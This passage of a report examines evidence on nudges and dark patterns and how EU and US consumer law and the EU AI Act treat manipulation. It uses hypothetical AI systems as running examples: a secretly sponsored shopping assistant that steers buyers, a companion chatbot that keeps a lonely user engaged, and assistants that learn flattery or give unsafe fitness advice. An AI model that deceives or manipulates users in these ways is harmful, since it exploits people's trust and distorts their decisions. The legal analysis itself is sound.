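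The 1.4-point figure also leaves out defaults. The nudge units could rarely change one, and DellaVigna and Linos excluded the only trial that did. The figure therefore describes reminders, simpler letters, social comparisons and similar nudges. It converts to a d of roughly 0.05, which is close to Maier and colleagues' corrected average. This makes their average more believable for weak nudges, even if the bell curve is wrong.

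DellaVigna and Linos also asked people to predict the nudge units' results. The median guess was 4 points, nearly three times the actual effect. People who designed nudges for a living guessed much more accurately, with a median of about 2 points.

Corrections are still necessary where no complete record exists. In *No evidence that nonincentivized behavioral interventions effectively mitigate climate change*, Hardaker, Asanov and colleagues (2026) re-examined 144 estimates from 91 field studies of attempts to make people's behaviour greener without paying them. The average effect was d = 0.09 in the desired direction before correction and 0.00 after it. With the correction, the data were about 64 times as likely if the true average was zero as if it was not.

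This result relied almost entirely on a different kind of correction from the one Schimmack criticises. This correction fits a line to the studies' effects, plotted against their precision, to estimate what a perfectly precise study would find. If small studies report large effects and big studies report tiny ones, the estimate moves towards zero. When Hardaker and colleagues left out models of this kind, the average effect was 0.06 and the data no longer favoured either answer.

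Whether to leave out small studies depends on why they find larger effects. Publication bias is one reason. But DellaVigna and Linos note that researchers who nudge people in person tend to use smaller samples, and nudging in person may work better. If so, fitting a line to effect size against sample size would make the larger effects of in-person nudges look like publication bias.

Only 11 of the 144 climate estimates came from interventions classed as nudges. Their average effect was still 0.17 after correction, and the evidence slightly favoured a real effect. The average for social comparisons fell to about 0.01. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of the effectiveness of social norms messaging* (2025) reports a similar result for health, where a small average effect across 89 studies disappeared after correction. The evidence against a useful average effect is therefore fairly strong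 for messages about what other people do, but much weaker for defaults.

### Telling people about the nudge

In 2009 the philosopher Luc Bovens wrote that nudges "work best in the dark". Researchers have tested this with disclosure comparisons.

In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged* (2015), George Loewenstein and colleagues tested whether a default still influences people who are told about it. Participants filled in a hypothetical advance directive, a record of the medical treatment someone wants if they become too ill to say. The researchers told some participants about the form's default before they chose, and told others afterwards and let them change their answers. The default still influenced both groups.

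Hendrik Bruns and colleagues got a similar result in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* (2018). In their laboratory experiment, a default amount raised people's contributions towards reducing carbon emissions. Telling people that the default might influence them, what it was for, or both did not significantly change its effect.

Bruns and colleagues (2025) combined the results of 23 publications with 15,855 participants. Disclosed nudges changed choices slightly more than hidden ones, by 0.12 on a scale similar to Cohen's d (confidence interval 0.01 to 0.23). This advantage is probably not real. It was only 0.04 in preregistered tests, and it disappeared when they used only studies that included a group without any nudge. Some of the disclosures also asked people to help the researchers, which is itself a nudge.

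Even so, researchers have found little sign that disclosure weakens defaults. So defaults can work when people know their aim, at least in the situations researchers have tested, and these defaults weren't manipulative on Strudler's definition. But participants may still have been unaware of the effect on them. Someone who reads that a default might sway her can easily conclude that it sways other people but not her.

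There is hardly any evidence on nudges other than defaults, which account for 88% of the effects in the meta-analysis. Nine of the effects on people's choices came from information nudges. These were slightly weaker with disclosure, but the difference could be due to chance. Only two experiments took place in the field with real consequences. If framing depends on people not noticing it, these studies could easily have missed that.

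Many of the studies are also hard to interpret because they had no group without a nudge. If a nudge had no effect, revealing it can't make it weaker, so comparing disclosed and undisclosed versions will show no difference, even if disclosure weakens nudges that work. Michaelsen (2024) adds in *Transparency and nudging* that almost all experiments on people's behaviour disclosed the nudge in a written statement, which some people may have skipped.

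Most of these experiments nudged people towards goals they might well approve of, such as protecting the environment, giving to charity or looking after their health. A default may even become more persuasive when people learn that it serves a good cause. A shopper who reads the notice on a sponsored shopping assistant would learn that her adviser has a conflict of interest, so the notice could have a very different effect.

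*Emotion Beyond Bias* (2026), a review, reports that how easily people are nudged depends on whether they already wanted the option, not on whether the nudge is disclosed. Similarly, in the iced-tea experiment, the flashed brand name worked only on thirsty people. This limit doesn't apply to every kind of influence, since companies have found ways to sell people things they don't want.

### Dark patterns

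Luguri and Strahilevitz (2021), in *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns*, told American participants that they had been automatically enrolled in an identity theft protection plan that would charge them after a free period. The experiment varied how hard it was to decline. The control group could simply decline. The mild dark-pattern version labelled acceptance as recommended and made people click through extra screens to refuse. The aggressive version added pages of information about identity theft that people couldn't skip until a timer ran out.

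Strahilevitz (2022) later presented the results to California's privacy regulator:

| Version | Stayed in the plan | Counting people who quit the experiment as refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark patterns | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 42% | 37% |

All three groups started with the same default, but only 11% of people kept it when leaving was easy. The obstacles and the wording account for the additional people who kept it in the other groups. This fits the idea that defaults work partly through effort, and it shows how a company can strengthen a default by making it harder to leave.

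The aggressive version was the most effective and probably the easiest to notice. It provoked a strong backlash, but people could be annoyed by the obstacles and still give in, so noticing them gave little protection. A test for manipulation based only on hidden influence would therefore miss some of the most effective tactics. The mild version more than doubled enrolment without making people angry, so a company that wants to keep its customers has good reason to prefer it.

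The aggressive version added 31 percentage points to enrolment, about 22 times the average effect in the nudge units' trials. The two figures come from very different settings, but they show why evidence about one technique is a poor guide to influence in general. Weak results for letters about what the neighbours do don't justify dismissing dark patterns, nor do strong results for obstructive designs justify fearing every reminder. Dark patterns also differ from one another in their effects. *Dark patterns in online shopping* (Sin, Harris and colleagues, 2022) describes an experiment on cookie notices by Nouwens and colleagues. Removing the "reject all" button from the first page raised consent, but blocking the page until visitors responded didn't raise it compared with showing a banner.

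Luguri and Strahilevitz also found that less educated people were significantly more susceptible to the mild dark patterns, though a later experiment casts doubt on this finding. If the finding holds, it suggests that some groups need more protection than others, which would matter for a definition of manipulation based on exploited weakness.

Zac, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Dark patterns and consumer vulnerability*, recruited 2,500 people in Britain, supposedly to review the website of an investment product called BeanStocks. Afterwards, a pop-up offered to let them invest at least £10. For some people, the button for rejecting the offer was a faint grey instead of red. Others saw wording that shamed them for refusing, or found the offer hard to get out of. These tactics worked on every group, with only weak evidence that income, education or age made a difference.

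Zac and colleagues think their experiment was more realistic because people who accepted the offer went straight to a page that asked for payment. In the earlier experiment, the price of the plan hardly affected how many people took it, perhaps because participants didn't believe they would have to pay. The criticism is fair, but the two experiments also used different products, tactics and countries, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflicting results on education.

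The payment page also made the dark patterns less effective, because some people who had clicked "accept" backed out when they had to pay. Zac and colleagues conclude that people are most vulnerable when a company already has their card details and can complete a sale with one click. An AI shopping assistant with permission to place orders would put its users in that position, and might complete a sale without a click.

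## Consumer law on misleading and aggressive practices

Courts and regulators have dealt with hidden sponsors and obstructive subscription menus for years without agreeing on a definition of manipulation. In the European Union they mostly rely on the European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005). It covers nearly everything a business does to promote or sell something to consumers, and member states have written its rules into their national laws. A court can find a practice unfair in any of three ways:

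1. It is on a blacklist of practices that are always unfair (Annex I).
2. It is misleading (Articles 6 and 7) or aggressive (Articles 8 and 9).
3. It falls short of the care that people can expect from an honest business, and it materially distorts consumers' behaviour or is likely to (Article 5).

A company materially distorts someone's behaviour if it appreciably impairs her ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes a choice about a product that she would not otherwise have made. The EU's AI Act reuses the phrase in its ban on manipulation. Like Qiu and Mei's formula for commercial influence, this definition compares what she did with what she would have done without the practice. But a court doesn't have to calculate anything, and a likely effect is enough. Influence alone is not unlawful, and the directive's preamble allows legitimate product placement, branding and special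 offers as long as people can still make an informed decision.

### Misleading claims

Under Article 6, a company misleads people if it gives them false information, or if its overall presentation is likely to deceive them even if every statement is true. The falsehood or deception must concern a listed matter, such as the product's qualities, its price, any sponsorship or the motives for the practice, and must be likely to change a decision.

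In 2008 a group of Italian supermarkets advertised discounts of up to 50%, including one on a laptop. A customer went to a shop in Trento during the promotion, but it didn't have the laptop. The Italian competition authority fined the companies, and an Italian court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether deceiving customers was enough to break the EU rule on misleading practices. In its Trento Sviluppo judgment of 2013, the Court held that the deception must also be likely to affect a customer's decision, but that deciding to enter a shop counts as such a decision. By the same reasoning, an AI assistant could break the law by misleading a shopper into visiting a sponsor's website, even if she bought nothing there.

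The Court went further in a 2015 judgment about the Hungarian cable company UPC, which had told a departing customer the wrong end date for the period he had paid for. As a result, he paid for a few days he didn't want. The Court held that a false statement to a single customer can be a misleading practice, even if the company made an honest mistake and the customer could have found the right date himself. Under the hidden-influence account, either of those facts would excuse the company.

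### What companies leave out

Article 7 covers omissions. A company breaks it by leaving out information that the average consumer needs to make an informed decision, by presenting that information unclearly or too late, or by failing to identify its commercial intent when the context doesn't make it clear. As with misleading claims, the omission must be likely to change the consumer's decision.

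The rule about commercial intent comes close to banning companies from keeping people unaware of that intent. But a court looks at what the company disclosed and what was apparent from the context, and does not have to establish what any particular customer thought. Concealment does not become lawful because a shopper guesses that someone is paying for the advice.

In Canal Digital Danmark (2016), the Court of Justice considered advertisements for television packages at 99 or 149 kroner a month that gave much less prominence to a further charge of 389 kroner every six months. The charge raised the cost of the cheaper package to about 164 kroner a month, roughly two-thirds more than the advertised price. The Court held that highlighting one part of a price is misleading if it is likely to make the offer seem better than it is and to affect people's decisions. When judging omissions, national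 courts must allow for the limited time and space in an advertisement. The provider of a chatbot that writes several paragraphs about headphones could hardly rely on those limits to justify leaving out a sentence about its sponsor.

Some hidden advertising is on the blacklist, so the authorities don't have to show that it is likely to affect decisions. The blacklist includes paid promotion disguised as editorial content, and sellers who pretend to be consumers. Since 2022 it has also included search results that don't clearly disclose advertisements or payments for a higher ranking.

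### Pressure and obstruction

Article 8 defines a practice as aggressive if it significantly impairs the average consumer's freedom of choice through harassment, coercion or undue influence, and is likely to change her decision. Undue influence means exploiting a position of power to pressure a consumer in a way that significantly limits her ability to make an informed decision, even without using or threatening force.

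A practice doesn't have to be hidden to count as aggressive. Article 9 lists what a court should consider, including the timing and persistence of the practice, abusive language, any serious misfortune that the company knowingly exploits, and burdensome obstacles to ending a contract. The last of these covers the "roach motel", a design that makes a service easy to join but hard to leave. The blacklist also bans one kind of guilt trip, in which customers are explicitly told that the seller's job or livelihood is in danger if they don't buy.

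An aggressive practice can nevertheless work through the customer's ignorance. In the Wind Tre case of 2018, two Italian phone companies had sold SIM cards with internet and voicemail services already switched on, and charged customers who didn't switch them off. The Court of Justice held that this was unsolicited supply if the companies had not properly told customers about the services and their cost. The blacklist treats unsolicited supply as aggressive in all circumstances. It did not matter that customers might have had to act deliberately to use some of the services, or that they could have turned them off, because people cannot freely choose to pay for something if nobody has told them that it costs money.

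The Orange Polska case of 2019 concerned more visible pressure. A courier brought customers a phone contract they had ordered, and they had to decide whether to sign it while he waited. The Court held that this was not aggressive in itself if customers had been able to read the terms beforehand. It could become aggressive if the courier made them uncomfortable or confused their thinking, for example by warning that the terms would be worse if they delayed, or that his employer would give him a poor rating. The Court described undue influence as "the forced conditioning of the consumer's will".

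A chatbot could easily imitate that courier by inventing a deadline or claiming that it would be hurt if the user left. It is less clear that a chatbot has a position of power over someone who can close the chat. A user who relies on it every day for advice or company would have a stronger case that it does than one who has only asked it about headphones.

### The average consumer

These rules generally rely on the average consumer, an imaginary person who is reasonably well-informed, observant and circumspect. The Court of Justice set out this test in 1998, in a dispute about egg-box labels. The European Parliament and Council adopted the test and added that it is "not a statistical test". National judges decide for themselves how a typical consumer would react.

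Therefore, nobody has to prove that a practice misled anyone. National courts or authorities can order a company to stop a practice without proof of loss, intention or negligence, and can act before the practice has begun. They also do not have to rely on customers' accounts of why they bought something, which Nisbett and Wilson's work gives good reason to distrust. However, a judge's intuition can replace evidence about real people.

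Courts seldom rely on behavioural data. A German judge who belongs to an advertisement's audience, for example, can usually rely on their own experience to decide how people will understand it. This may work for a newspaper advertisement but is riskier for unfamiliar techniques, whose effects people predict badly, as DellaVigna and Linos found with nudges.

The directive also sets no threshold for how many people must change their minds before the average consumer is considered to have done so. The chatbot in the experiment by Salvi and colleagues persuaded many people, but probably not a majority. One judge could conclude that the average consumer would have resisted it, and another that such a powerful technique was clearly likely to distort that consumer's decision.

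The Court of Justice considered the psychology of the average consumer in Case C-646/22 *Compass Banca*. Between 2015 and 2018, the Italian bank Compass Banca offered customers seeking a personal loan an unrelated insurance policy at the same time. Customers might have assumed that they couldn't get the loan without the insurance, and the competition authority treated the practice as aggressive. According to Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), the Italian court asked whether the average consumer should be understood as more than the rational decision-maker of traditional economics.

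In November 2024 the Court of Justice of the EU held that even a reasonably well-informed person can have cognitive biases, and that courts may take them into account. IPPT's *CJEU* (2025) summarises the limits of this ruling. A risk of bias does not by itself prove that a practice materially distorts consumers' behaviour. Offering a loan and insurance together is not aggressive in itself, even if it is likely to create a bias, because it does not necessarily involve pressure. Once an authority has found the practice unfair, it can require a cooling-off period between the two contracts if no equally effective measure would restrict the business less. Lewis Silkin's *European court considers cognitive bias when applying average consumer test* (2024) notes that offering the two together could still be misleading.

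The Court also used "framing" to describe the joint offer itself. *Who is the average consumer?* (Recent developments in European Consumer Law, 2024) points out that the term usually refers to a cognitive bias. The case was therefore not about wording like the surgeon's survival rates, though the ruling on biases presumably applies to such wording too.

Hinrichs and De Hert call the judgment a cautious update, which seems fair. A consumer organisation can now cite an experiment on biases in court without facing the objection that the average consumer has no biases. But the Court did not explain how strong such evidence must be, and judges can still decide without any.

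### Personal weaknesses and personal messages

The average-consumer test gives little protection to people who are easier to fool. Luzak (2025), in *European “consumer” notion*, highlights a passage in Compass Banca saying that a practice is not banned if it would mislead only someone "very credulous or naïve". This makes sense for a poster, since nearly every advertisement will confuse somebody, but less sense for a system that can identify credulous people and save its least plausible claims for them.

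Under Article 5(3) of the directive, a court assesses a practice from the perspective of the average member of a vulnerable group if the practice is likely to distort only that group's behaviour and the company should have foreseen this. The group must be clearly identifiable and vulnerable because of "mental or physical infirmity, age or credulity". The court also takes the perspective of a group's average member when a company directs a practice at that group, such as children.

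The lonely man with the companion chatbot doesn't obviously fit any of these categories. Under the European Commission's 2021 guidance, the list is illustrative and vulnerability can depend on circumstances, but the guidance does not bind courts. He might have a better case under Article 9, because his divorce could count as a serious misfortune. But the company must be aware of the misfortune, and it is debatable whether a company is aware of something a user has told only its chatbot.

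Personalisation also makes it harder to identify a typical recipient. If an assistant writes a different message for each shopper, a judge could treat each shopper as a group of one, but would then need to know a lot about that person. Examining the instructions behind the messages would be more practical, since these may be the same for everyone. The judge could then consider how a typical shopper would respond to an assistant with those instructions. This approach would work less well if the assistant had learned different tactics for different people.

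Consumer advocates would rather change the law's basic concepts. *Checklist Towards the Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the European consumer organisation BEUC, recommends defining the average consumer in a way that reflects everyone's potential vulnerability online. DSA Observatory (2026) proposes stating explicitly that a company breaches its duty of care if it exploits "digital vulnerability". These proposals suit systems that can find a weak point in almost anyone. But if everyone is vulnerable, courts will still need a way to distinguish exploitation from ordinary advertising and to give extra protection to those who need it most.

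### Deception and unfairness in the United States

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces a ban on unfair or deceptive practices. Its 1983 policy statement defines deception as a material representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably. "Material" means likely to affect their choices. As in Europe, the agency doesn't need to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone or that any particular customer was deceived.

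The American standard is clearer about how many people must be misled. A practice can be deceptive if it misleads a significant minority of reasonable consumers. In a 1973 case about Firestone tyres, a federal appeals court wrote that a finding of deception would be hard to overturn if an advertisement had misled 10% or 15% of buyers. A regulator could compare such a figure directly with experimental results, although the percentage of people misled may differ from the percentage who change their choice.

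Unfairness is a separate test. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh. A small loss to many people can count as substantial. Secret steering that made a million shoppers each overpay by $5 would cost them $5 million in total, and shoppers can't reasonably avoid an overcharge they have no way of discovering. But the FTC does not ordinarily treat emotional harm as enough, so it would have difficulty bringing a case against a chatbot that upset people without causing them financial loss.

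In 2020 the FTC applied these principles to LendEDU, a website that compared student loans and other financial products. The site described its information as objective, but according to the FTC it sold companies higher rankings. LendEDU agreed to pay $350,000. The case closely resembles the sponsored shopping assistant, except that LendEDU had explicitly promised to be objective.

The Amazon Prime case concerned obstructing customers as well as concealing information from them. The FTC sued in 2023, alleging that Amazon had enrolled people in its Prime subscription without their consent and made cancelling so laborious that staff named the process "Iliad", after Homer's epic. The FTC relied partly on a law that requires online sellers to disclose the terms of a recurring charge and obtain express informed consent. Shortly before the trial, the judge ruled that Amazon had broken that law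 by collecting payment details before it disclosed the terms.

In September 2025 Amazon settled with the FTC for $2.5 billion, including $1.5 billion for refunds, without admitting wrongdoing. It also had to provide a clear button for declining Prime, which could no longer read "No, I don't want Free Shipping". Customers received automatic refunds if they had joined through the disputed screens and used no more than three Prime benefits in any 12-month period. Low use is a sensible proxy for unawareness, since someone who hardly uses a subscription may not know they have it. Some heavier users could claim a refund by stating that they had joined unintentionally or had tried and failed to cancel. Customers' state of mind therefore mattered in deciding whom to repay, although the FTC had not needed to establish it for each customer in order to sue.

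In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, October 2026). It reportedly sought documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, which suggests it was more interested in the companies' conduct and promises about safety than in covert selling. Axios reported later that month that the agency had also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

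### The shopping assistant under both systems

If an authority discovers that the headphone maker is secretly paying for recommendations, both the maker and the company that runs the assistant could face a case, and several rules might apply.

| Rule | Why it might apply | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| EU, misleading omission | The assistant hides the payment | Would knowing about it be likely to change the average consumer's decision? |
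| EU, misleading action | Slanted advice looks impartial | Does the overall presentation imply that it is impartial? |
| EU, blacklist | Someone has paid to promote a product | Is a recommendation in a chat a "search result"? |
| EU, aggressive practice | The shopper depends on the assistant's advice | Does the assistant apply any pressure? |
| US, deception | The assistant omits a payment that shoppers would care about | Do reasonable shoppers already expect such payments? |
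| US, unfairness | People may buy worse or dearer headphones | Is the total loss substantial, and could they have avoided it? |

The strongest cases are for misleading omission in Europe and deception in the United States. A shopper would want to know that her adviser has a financial interest, and experiments like Salvi and colleagues' help show that sponsored advice can change decisions. The authority would not have to show that the shopper failed to notice anything, but it would need evidence of the payment, which is more likely to be in contracts and system instructions than in transcripts.

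A notice on page 14 of the terms would probably not protect the company from liability. European law treats unclear or untimely information as an omission, and the FTC has long held that fine print does not correct a misleading impression. Its endorsement guides also call for clear disclosure of connections that audiences don't expect and that might affect how much they trust an endorsement.

If the assistant prominently discloses that the maker pays for its recommendations, the case is much weaker, even if the shopper underestimates how much the sales talk affects her. Neither legal system requires companies to make people aware of that effect. Unless the assistant also makes misleading claims, applies improper pressure or causes another legally recognised injury, it may legally exploit her confidence in her own judgement.

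An assistant might also learn to favour one brand without anyone paying for it, because doing so increased sales during training. The lack of a human plan would not excuse the company, so the law avoids one of the main difficulties with influencer-centred definitions of manipulation. But there would be no secret sponsor to disclose, and the authority might have to show that the advice misrepresented the headphones themselves. European courts and authorities can require a company to produce evidence for its factual claims and can treat the claims as inaccurate if it doesn't. This power would help with a claim about battery life, but not much with a one-sided selection of true facts.

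### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission proposed replacing the directive with the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), which would keep the existing rules on misleading and aggressive practices and add new ones for digital markets. It would be a regulation, so it would apply directly in all 27 member states without national versions. As the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) explains, this would allow the Commission to enforce the rules itself in some cross-border cases, with fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover.

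Article 10 of the proposal would ban online interfaces that are likely to "deceive or manipulate" consumers or otherwise materially distort their behaviour. Courts may eventually have to decide what "manipulate" covers that "deceive" does not. A new blacklist would name particular dark patterns, and the Commission could extend it without another law being passed.

The proposal would also widen the vulnerability rule to cover any misfortune or circumstance serious enough to impair a consumer's judgement. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* and note that continuing to use a service would count as a decision. Both changes could help the lonely man, whose chatbot encourages him to stay and may not be selling him anything else. However, the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog reports that the Commission's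 preferred option in its impact assessment included a broader ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities. The proposal's article on such advertising does not include that ban.

Article 26 is the most relevant provision for shopping assistants because it covers software that can make contracts for a consumer. Legal 500's *Digital Fairness Act Targets AI Agents* (2026) explains that users could choose whether to confirm every purchase, only some or none. But if the provider is paid for proposing a contract, or has another conflict of interest, the agent would have to disclose this and get confirmation every time, whatever the user had chosen. An assistant that recommends headphones but leaves the purchase to the shopper may fall outside this article, though the rules on misleading omissions and manipulative interfaces could still apply.

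Mandatory confirmation lets the shopper stop a sponsored purchase, but it doesn't improve the assistant's advice. If the assistant has already talked her out of the alternatives, she may confirm anyway. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) argues in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the proposal as a whole relies too much on users to protect themselves. Klenk makes a similar complaint about teaching victims to spot manipulation.

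Agents raise a further difficulty because, as Busch points out in *Agentic AI and consumer protection*, consumer law assumes that a human decides what to buy. Disclosure rules reflect the limits of human attention, which don't apply to software. A shopping agent could read all the terms instantly and still be deceived by a product page designed to mislead software, so the average consumer is a poor guide to how it would react.

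The Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal in early December 2026. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, have to negotiate the text, and the rules would apply 12 months after the final law enters into force. In *Digitalregeln*, Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) cite a timetable under which the act would be fully binding by 2030 at the latest. Until then, the 2005 directive continues to apply.

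## The European Union's ban on subliminal and exploitative AI

The EU's AI Act has banned some manipulation by AI since 2 February 2025, while the Digital Fairness Act is still a proposal. The ban covers all kinds of decisions, not just purchases, and companies that break it can be fined up to €35 million or 7% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It is much harder to break than consumer law because it applies only to manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm.

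The main ban is in Article 5(1)(a). The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) set out four conditions, all of which must hold:

1. Someone places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system deploys subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
3. The technique has the objective or the effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. This means appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision, so that they make one they would not otherwise have made.
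4. The distorted behaviour causes someone significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The ban also requires a plausible causal link from the technique, through the distorted behaviour, to the harm. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, a commentary by the data protection think tank Future of Privacy Forum, treats this link as a fifth condition.

Article 5(1)(b) contains a second ban with much the same structure, but it applies to systems that exploit a vulnerability due to someone's age, disability or "specific social or economic situation", rather than to systems that use a particular kind of technique. The AI Act therefore uses both of the tests that philosophers have proposed for manipulation, one based mostly on hidden influence and the other on exploited weakness, and adds a requirement of harm to each.

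In the Commission's original 2021 proposal, the first ban covered only subliminal techniques and only systems meant to distort behaviour. After amendments from the European Parliament, the final text also covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, unintended effects, and harm to groups, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. The second ban gained its reference to social and economic situations. Without these changes, the law would hardly have applied to chatbots, which rarely use subliminal techniques as psychologists define them.

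The AI Act does not define "subliminal", "manipulative", "deceptive" or "significant harm", so much depends on how the Commission interprets these terms. The Commission's guidelines are not binding (European Commission, *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025), and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### What counts as subliminal

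*Recital 29*, part of the AI Act's preamble, describes subliminal components as sounds, images or video that people cannot perceive. This is close to the definition psychologists use, but the Commission's is much broader. Paragraphs 64 and 65 of its guidelines describe subliminal techniques as inherently covert and able to influence people who remain unaware of the influence, how it works, or its effects on their decisions, values or opinions.

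These alternatives closely match the broad definition that Bermúdez and colleagues proposed in 2023, and are too broad in the same way. On a literal reading, even honest advice from a chatbot is subliminal, because the shopper can't say exactly how it convinced her.

The European Commission can hardly have meant this, since it also wants authorities to interpret the bans narrowly, because violations interfere the most with other people's freedoms and carry the highest fines. The high fines make sense as a reason, but the interference with freedoms seems to support a broad interpretation. A court might prefer the recital's narrower definition. This would probably make little difference for chatbots, because a technique outside that definition can still qualify as manipulative or deceptive.

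Most of the Commission's examples are subliminal in the old sense. Five of the seven involve stimuli that people don't notice:

- text or images flashed during a video
- speech that is very quiet or masked by other sounds
- faint physical sensations
- pictures hidden inside other pictures
- images or sounds that the senses can't detect at all under normal conditions

The last is puzzling, because a sound that the ear can't pick up has no obvious way of reaching the brain.

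Experiments provide little evidence that such stimuli change behaviour much. A company that hid slogans in its videos would meet the condition about technique, but it probably wouldn't distort anyone's behaviour enough to cause significant harm. The practices that best fit the word "subliminal" are therefore among the least likely to break the ban. This is true even if the company aims to distort behaviour. Under Article 5(1)(a), that aim can be enough to meet the third condition, but harm must still be reasonably likely, and a technique that has no effect wouldn't cause any.

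The EU's Audiovisual Media Services Directive is stricter about television advertising. It bans subliminal techniques in commercials, so a flashed slogan can break the rule even if it affects no one. The European Audiovisual Observatory, which tracks media law, links this rule to the Commission's example of messages flashed during a video.

The two remaining examples are more relevant to conversation. "Temporal manipulation" means altering users' sense of time in a way that makes them impatient and dependent. Misdirection means drawing attention to one thing so that people miss another. Li's simulated shopping assistant did something similar with its one-sided questions, but so does any advertisement that dwells on a product's strengths.

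The Commission also describes an AI system that uses subliminal techniques to help people learn a language. It does not consider this manipulative if the system is transparent and the user freely consents. The user then knows what the stimulus is for, even though she doesn't perceive it. So the Commission, like critics of the secretly sponsored assistant, seems to care more about whether users know the aim than whether they perceive the stimulus.

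### Influence that people notice

The European Commission describes purposefully manipulative techniques as designed, or objectively aiming, to influence people in ways that undermine their autonomy. They typically exploit biases, psychological weaknesses or the situation someone is in. Recital 29 includes techniques that people notice but are "not able to control or resist".

Under the law, therefore, a technique can be manipulative even if the person is aware of it. The law can cover the casino's gambler, who sees the free bet and takes it anyway. The "roach motel" is a less obvious case, since a customer on the sixth cancellation screen could still cancel by clicking through the rest. But the Commission says that dark patterns count as manipulative or deceptive techniques when they are likely to cause significant harm, so it presumably thinks a technique can count even if people are able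 to resist it.

It is hard to test whether someone could have resisted an influence. A disclosure comparison can show that the influence still works when people know about it, but not whether they wanted to resist it. Evidence that people tried to resist and failed would be better. For example, a gambler might have set himself a spending limit or asked the casino to block his account before the free bet drew him back.

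Deceptive techniques involve false or misleading information that deceives people, or aims to, and influences their behaviour. Since 2 August 2026, chatbots in the EU have had to tell users that they are talking to an AI, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). The Commission thinks such notices reduce the risk of deception but may not always remove it. The notice would make little difference to the headphone buyer, because she already knows she is talking to software and the notice doesn't tell her who is paying for the software's advice.

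### Manipulation that nobody intended

The European Commission does not read "purposefully" as requiring that a person have a purpose, though the word suggests it. Citing Carroll and colleagues, the Commission says in paragraph 69 that a system may learn manipulative techniques because its training data contain many examples of them. A system may also learn them because the people whose feedback trains it rate them more highly. The AI Act's definition of an AI system includes systems with implicit objectives, so the Commission reasons that the objective of distorting behaviour can belong to the system itself.

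This avoids the problem that automated A/B testing poses for influencer-centred definitions. But the Commission exempts manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken appropriate measures against any significant harm that is reasonably likely. It treats a chatbot's accidental falsehoods in much the same way, particularly if the provider has warned users about them, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health.

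It is unclear how an authority would distinguish a learned technique from an incidental one. Occasional flattery is presumably incidental, while flattery that an assistant has learned to use on customers who are about to leave is not. For the cases in between, testers could use Carroll and colleagues' approach to intent. For instance, they could make simulated users react badly to flattery and see whether the assistant finds another way to keep them talking.

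One of the Commission's examples resembles Gabriel and colleagues' fitness assistant. A well-being chatbot intended to keep people healthy pushes some users to exercise without rest or water. If a user could foreseeably follow this advice and have a heart attack, and the provider has not taken appropriate precautions, the ban applies even though the provider did not intend the harm. The fitness assistant might break the law for the same reason if the risks it did not disclose were serious enough.

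### Showing that behaviour was distorted

The third condition's wording comes from the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, as does much of the European Commission's interpretation. A likely effect is enough to meet the condition, and authorities should normally consider how an average individual in the targeted group would react. But if messages are highly personalised, or a system affects particular vulnerable people, paragraph 81 allows an authority to examine specific individuals instead. This would help with an assistant that writes a different sales pitch for every customer, though the authority would still have to find out how each pitch affected its recipient.

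The ban applies only if the AI system has a substantial effect on behaviour by appreciably reducing people's ability to make an informed decision. The Commission says an informed decision requires people to understand their options, the risks and benefits of each, and how the AI system might affect their own behaviour. The last requirement goes further than consumer law. Under the guidelines, a shopper who knows about the sponsor might still not be making an informed decision if she doesn't know how strongly the assistant can sway her. On a literal reading, the same would be true of a large share of chatbot users.

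Under paragraph 84, there must be sufficient indication that a technique is likely to have such effects, based on the circumstances, "existing scientific knowledge and methods" and whatever is known about the system's impact in real life. Judges in consumer cases often rely instead on their own sense of how people react.

If this standard is taken seriously, a case based on behavioural priming would fail, but one based on experiments like the one by Salvi and colleagues would have support. But an experiment with one assistant is weak evidence about another with different instructions. The best evidence would usually be the company's own tests on its users, which outsiders can't see. The Commission says only that a system's opacity "may affect" whether an authority finds a causal link, and doesn't say in whose favour.

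### Children, debtors and the lonely

The second ban protects people who are vulnerable because of their age, a disability or their social or economic situation. The European Commission gives the example of an AI toy that keeps children interested by praising them for riskier and riskier challenges, such as climbing furniture or handling sharp objects. In another example, software targets people in poor postcodes with advertisements for predatory loans and similar products.

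Article 5(1)(b) does not require that the system appreciably impaired anyone's ability to make an informed decision. In the Commission's view, the person's vulnerability has already reduced it. This should make cases easier to prove. If a system tries to sell unnecessary insurance to confused elderly people, an authority doesn't have to show that the sales talk confused them further. But it must still show that the system materially distorted their behaviour, which here seems to mean little more than changing it substantially.

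The ban on exploitative AI clearly protects children and people in extreme poverty, and temporary unemployment, heavy debts or migration status may also be enough to qualify someone. In paragraph 109, the Commission says that "grievances or loneliness" are not enough, because anyone can experience them, but that exploiting them may fall under the first ban. (The Commission may mean grief rather than grievances.)

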